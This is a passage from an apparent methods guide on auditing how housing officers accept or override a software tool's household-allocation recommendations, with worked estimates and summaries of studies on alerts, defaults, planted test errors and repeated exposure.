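The audit has to include accepted recommendations, because any that an officer silently disagreed with will be among them. In Park and colleagues' sample, reviewers judged that 7% of the alerts doctors overrode were clinically appropriate, compared with 7.7% of those they apparently accepted. An audit of overrides alone would have missed this similarity and might have suggested that doctors were good at spotting bad alerts.

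Suppose the manager draws 100 cases at random from the 940 acceptances and adds all 60 overrides. Someone from outside the office asks the officer who handled each case whether the recommended household was the right choice, given what she knew when she made the decision.

| | Cases in the log | Cases audited | Officer disagreed with the recommendation | Estimated disagreements in the whole log |
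|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 940 | 100 | 25 | 235 |
| Overridden | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 70 | 280 |

The estimated share of recommendations that officers disagree with is:

*d* = (940 × 0.25 + 45) / 1,000 = 28%

So officers agreed with about 72% of the recommendations, not 94%. Dividing the 70 disagreements by the 160 audited cases would give a disagreement rate of 44%, which is too high because the audit covers every override but only about one acceptance in nine.

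The manager can now estimate the other two unknowns in the override equation. Officers acted on 45 of an estimated 280 disagreements, so *a* is about 0.16. They overrode 15 of the estimated 720 recommendations they agreed with, so *s* is about 0.02.

These figures depend on which 100 acceptances she happened to draw. The standard error of the 25% is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8.5 points. Acceptances make up 94% of the log, so the margin for *d* is about 8 points, and its interval runs from about 20% to 36%. As *d* rises across that range, *a* falls from 0.23 to 0.13, so officers act on fewer than one disagreement in four throughout the interval.

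At fifteen minutes a case, the audit takes 40 hours of officers' time and 40 hours of the auditor's. Auditing 400 acceptances would at least halve the margin of error, but would add 75 hours for the officers and 75 for the auditor. For most purposes, the smaller audit is enough to show that 94% is badly wrong.

#### Disagreements that nobody noticed at the time

Officers may have formed some of the 25 disagreements only during the audit. Suppose the log shows that officers never opened 40 of the 100 audited acceptances, and that 10 of the 25 disagreements are among those 40. By the same proportion, officers could not have known about 94 of the estimated 235 silent disagreements, but could have known about the other 141.

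If officers examined all 60 cases they overrode, they acted on 45 of the 186 disagreements they could have known about, or 24%. A shorter override form might lead them to act on more of the remaining 141. It would not affect the other 94 disagreements, which officers would have noticed only if they had opened the files.

#### Effects of the audit on officers

Officers who know an auditor may ask about any case will probably read files more carefully, at least for a while. The office should tell them that audits take place, but it can draw the sample after they have decided the cases, so they can't prepare particular ones. If the override rate jumps in the week of the announcement, the manager should analyse the earlier cases separately.

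### Whether a private answer is a sound standard

The 28% estimate assumes that officers tell the auditor what they think. They are more likely to be frank if an outsider asks the questions and gives the manager only totals. But then the manager won't learn of an urgent mistake that an officer reveals, such as a disabled applicant stuck in an unsuitable flat. The office should decide how the auditor will report such mistakes, and tell officers before they answer.

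People can misreport their own behaviour even when they answer honestly. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 surgeons after a hospital system cut the default from 30 doses to 12. None had noticed the change. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, but some of them mistakenly believed they had not. An auditor should therefore use the log to establish what an officer did, and ask her only for her judgement of the case.

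That judgement can be unreliable too. An officer who confirmed a recommendation may defend it to avoid looking careless. If the tenancy has since failed, she may misremember having had doubts. Suppose officers admit only half of their disagreements with accepted recommendations. The true share of disagreements among acceptances would then be 50%, not 25%, and *d* would be about 52%. If they admit every disagreement but also report disagreeing in 10% of the cases where they had agreed, the true share would be about 17% and *d* about 20%. Both calculations leave the 45 disagreements among overrides unchanged. Misreporting could therefore affect the estimate more than sampling error does, and auditing more cases wouldn't correct it.

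Asking officers within a few days of the decision would reduce hindsight bias. The auditor could also give them some anonymised files without marking the recommended household, and ask them to choose a household. Officers would have less reason to defend the software's choice if they didn't know which it was, but they also couldn't use anything they had learned by telephone.

Replacing officers with a panel of experts would not provide a perfect standard. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers of prescribing alerts wrote criteria for each type of alert and revised them until everyone agreed. Even with criteria, experts can disagree about individual cases. Park and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert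 was relevant and only 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

A panel would also be judging whether the allocation was right, which is different from whether the officer agreed with it. Her private answer is the best available evidence of her agreement, but the manager should present the 28% as an estimate of what officers say in confidence.

### Repeating cases to measure consistency

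When Vereschak and colleagues selected papers for their review, the lead researcher read each of 254 papers twice, two weeks apart. The second time, she reshuffled the order and did not look at her earlier notes. A housing office manager could judge 30 or 40 anonymised cases twice in the same way. Air traffic controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions, so the manager would probably reverse some decisions too.

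Suppose officers change their answer in 15% of the repeated cases. If each answer has the same small chance of being a slip, *e*, two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.15, so *e* ≈ 0.08

A few of the disagreements and a few of the agreements in the audit will therefore be slips. Because agreements are more common, slips add more disagreements than they remove. Correcting both groups of audited cases for slips lowers *d* from 28% to about 24%.

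Forty repeats at fifteen minutes each take ten hours. Officers may remember a striking case and repeat their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap before the repeat makes this less likely, but their views might change in the meantime, for example after new guidance on medical need.

### Varying the default and the cost of overriding

The audit suggests that officers let most of their disagreements pass, but it doesn't show why. To test whether the override form is responsible, the manager could randomly choose half of the officers to override with one click for two months while the rest continue to write a paragraph. Suppose the override rate is 15% with one click and 6% with the paragraph. Random assignment should make disagreement similar in the two groups, so the form is probably deterring overrides in about 9% of cases. Some of the extra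 overrides may be casual changes to recommendations that officers thought were fine, so the auditor should also ask officers about a sample of the one-click overrides.

She could also test the effect of the default by selecting the recommended household in advance on some screens and leaving the choice blank on others. Defaults can strongly affect behaviour. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, describes one in which staff ordered a follow-up platelet count for 7% of patients after a transfusion. This rose to 59.4% when the count became the default, and fell to 7.5% when the researchers reversed the change. Since orders fell again, staff had probably not just come to favour the test.

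*Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* describes the design of a hospital trial with two versions of an order form. One fills in the recommended ventilator setting, which the clinician can change with one click. The other fills in nothing but requires a reason if the clinician enters a volume above a set limit. A housing office could copy both forms.

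Requiring a reason takes officers' time, but it may also change their opinion. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, a plan for a trial on antibiotic prescribing, says that asking doctors to justify a prescription signals that they shouldn't normally write it. Defaults can have the same effect, and some of the surgeons said they had trusted the default number of doses as a guide to what was appropriate. So a longer form might reduce disagreement as well as discourage officers from acting on it. To separate these effects, the manager could ask a third group to write a paragraph whether they confirm or override. Their form would take just as long but would not imply that overrides in particular are suspect.

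Making overrides easier is safer than making them harder. In a trial described by Penn Medicine, a nearly unavoidable prescribing alert stopped doctors from reordering a risky drug combination in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% under normal practice. But the ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed, though none of them came to harm. A housing office that made overriding harder might similarly leave a family in a dangerous placement. If it does so at all, it should exempt urgent cases and agree in advance when to stop.

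### Planting errors in simulated cases

None of these steps shows whether officers would notice a serious mistake. A study can test this by planting mistakes and counting how many the officers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such items "canaries" and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or more training.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that airports use to test security officers during real work. The systems add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to some of the X-ray images that officers inspect. Real weapons are so rare that officers would otherwise get little practice. But some of the added images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective.

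Airport screeners can be tested with false images during real work because missing one doesn't let a weapon through, but a housing officer who misses a false recommendation might send a real family to the wrong home. The office should therefore test officers on invented households in a separate session. If officers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with an interval of roughly 45% to 75%. This rate doesn't measure how often officers disagree with ordinary recommendations, and the manager must leave these cases out of the override rate.

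*Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests a more demanding test. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the organisation gives her deliberately misleading information to check that her input is meaningful. In a simulated case, the software could respond to an override with a false claim that the household had already moved, and the evaluator could see whether the officer checked it.

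Writing forty believable files might take a week. Officers will probably be more careful than usual in a test session, or less careful because nobody's home is at stake. They may also trust the software less afterwards if they think the mistakes were its own, so it is best to hold the session after the main audit and explain it as soon as it ends. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to score well on it. If the manager used catch rates in appraisals, officers might try to spot tests instead of judging cases.

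### Following what happens to households

Officers can be wrong whether they agree or disagree with an automated decision. The manager can partly check their judgment by following households for a year to see whether they stay housed.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the on-time completion rate by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated assignment ended that practice. Neither an override rate nor a trust score would have measured this reduction.

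Comparing the results of accepted and overridden recommendations gives much weaker evidence unless acceptances and overrides were assigned at random, because officers override unusual cases. Nobody can see how a household would have done in the home it didn't get. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* developed statistical tools for this problem using bail decisions. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An average over all the judges would have hidden the 10% who did better.

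Tracking outcomes takes months, and it can distort the decisions under study. If officers know that the manager is counting failed tenancies, they may prefer applicants who seem likely to cope over those in greatest need.

### How repeated exposure distorts comparisons over time

An officer may respond quite differently to her five-hundredth recommendation than to her first. By then she may have learned when the software is right, lost patience with it, or stopped reading the files. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

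They propose comparing people who have had different amounts of exposure by the same date. They define these comparisons for decision outcomes, but the method also works for match rates, as in this invented example.

| Officer's experience by month six | Match rate in month six |
|---|---|
| Has never seen recommendations | 60% |
| Sees them for the first time | 70% |
| Has seen them since month one | 82% |
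| Saw them until month five, but no longer does | 66% |

The immediate effect of seeing recommendations is 10 percentage points (70 − 60), and getting used to them adds another 12 (82 − 70), for a total effect of 22 points. Officers who have lost access still match the software 6 points more often than those who never had it, so they seem to have learned to make some of the same choices. Wang and Baiocchi call this last comparison the skilling effect when the outcome is decision quality, and a negative value would suggest that people have lost skill.

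Comparing month one with month six can't separate these effects from other changes, such as a new block of flats or a more experienced team. Showing recommendations in a random half of each officer's cases halves her exposure to them, and what she learns from the software carries over to the cases she decides without it. If both effects grow in proportion to her past exposure, her match rate would eventually be 70 + (12 × 0.5), or 76%, with recommendations and 60 + (6 × 0.5), or 63%, without them. This design would then estimate an effect of 13 points instead of 22.

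Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways an experiment could change how people respond to advice. Someone who sees advice in only some cases may ignore it to treat all cases alike. Someone who sees too many recommendations for a demanding action may stop responding to them, as a housing officer might if the software kept recommending flats when few were free. Someone who sees the software make mistakes may follow its advice less, which is another reason to keep planted errors out of live work.

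In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge saw scores only for even-numbered cases, and seeing them could have affected decisions in the other cases. If so, the estimated switch rate of 19% might be too low for a court that used the tool every time. The researchers tested for this effect and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some decision-makers always have the software, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Over five months there are ten such patterns, so the design needs at least ten decision-makers, and many more for precise results. In simulations where decision-makers grew more inclined to follow the software, the design needed at least about 175 of them to estimate the software's overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation.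 It needed more than 3,600 when past exposure mattered less.

A typical housing office should therefore settle for introducing the software to teams in random order, then comparing new and experienced users in the same month. If the teams compete for the same flats or share opinions, one team's experience will affect another's decisions. Randomising whole offices would reduce this problem, but several offices would have to be willing to take part.

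The survey needs the same treatment. Vereschak and colleagues stress that first impressions shape trust, and that a study should last long enough to record trust at more than one stage of its development. The manager could survey each team after a week, three months and six months of use. If she surveyed everyone on the same date, some answers would reflect first impressions and others six months of use.

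### Interpreting the two results together

An override rate can't be judged high or low against a fixed percentage, because it depends partly on how consistently officers decide repeated cases. Each combination of override rate and stated acceptance has several possible explanations.

| Override rate | Stated acceptance | Rival explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Officers agree with most allocations; they like the system and have stopped reading files; they are trying to please the manager | Audit accepted cases in confidence, and test officers with planted errors in simulated cases |
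| Low | Low | Overriding takes too long or invites blame; the allocations are good but officers object to the policy | Ask about individual cases in confidence, then make overriding easier for a random half of officers |
| High | High | Officers value the system and correct it using facts it lacks; overriding is so easy that they do it out of habit; they like having advice but prefer their own choices | Read the recorded reasons, repeat some cases, and compare what happens to households |
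| High | Low | The recommendations are poor; officers reject good recommendations because they dislike the software; a recent failure has affected both measures | Ask officers to judge the same allocations without saying which came from the software, and compare results before and after the failure |

A low override rate with high stated acceptance does not by itself show that the software influences decisions, because officers might like it and still choose exactly as they would have without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how they split the money. Hiding the software's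 recommendation in some cases would show whether it changes housing officers' decisions.

The manager's office is in the low-override half of the table, and its survey answers are near the middle. Widespread agreement is unlikely, since the audit found that officers acted on only about one disagreement in six. She should next find out how many of the disagreements they didn't act on were in files that nobody had opened, because that determines whether to shorten the form or the queue.

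### What to disclose in a report

In its guidance on human review, ICO tells organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates, and to keep a log of overrides with reasons. Someone judging a study of acceptance also needs to know:

- which meaning of acceptance the study measured, with the exact wording of the questions
- what counted as an override, which cases the evaluator excluded, and the raw counts behind every rate
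- how many accepted recommendations nobody opened
- what an officer had to do to confirm and to override, which option was the default, and whether either changed during the study
- how many officers and cases the evaluator selected, how many gave answers, who asked the questions, and what officers had heard about how the manager would use the results
- the estimated disagreement with its interval, and how far it would move if officers had under-reported or over-reported their disagreements
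- how often two coders agreed, and how often officers gave the same answer to a repeated case
- how long officers had used the software, and any updates to it during the study
- separate results for different kinds of case and for overrides in each direction
- whether the study used planted errors, and when officers learned about them
- who chose the software, who paid for the evaluation, and who could have stopped its publication
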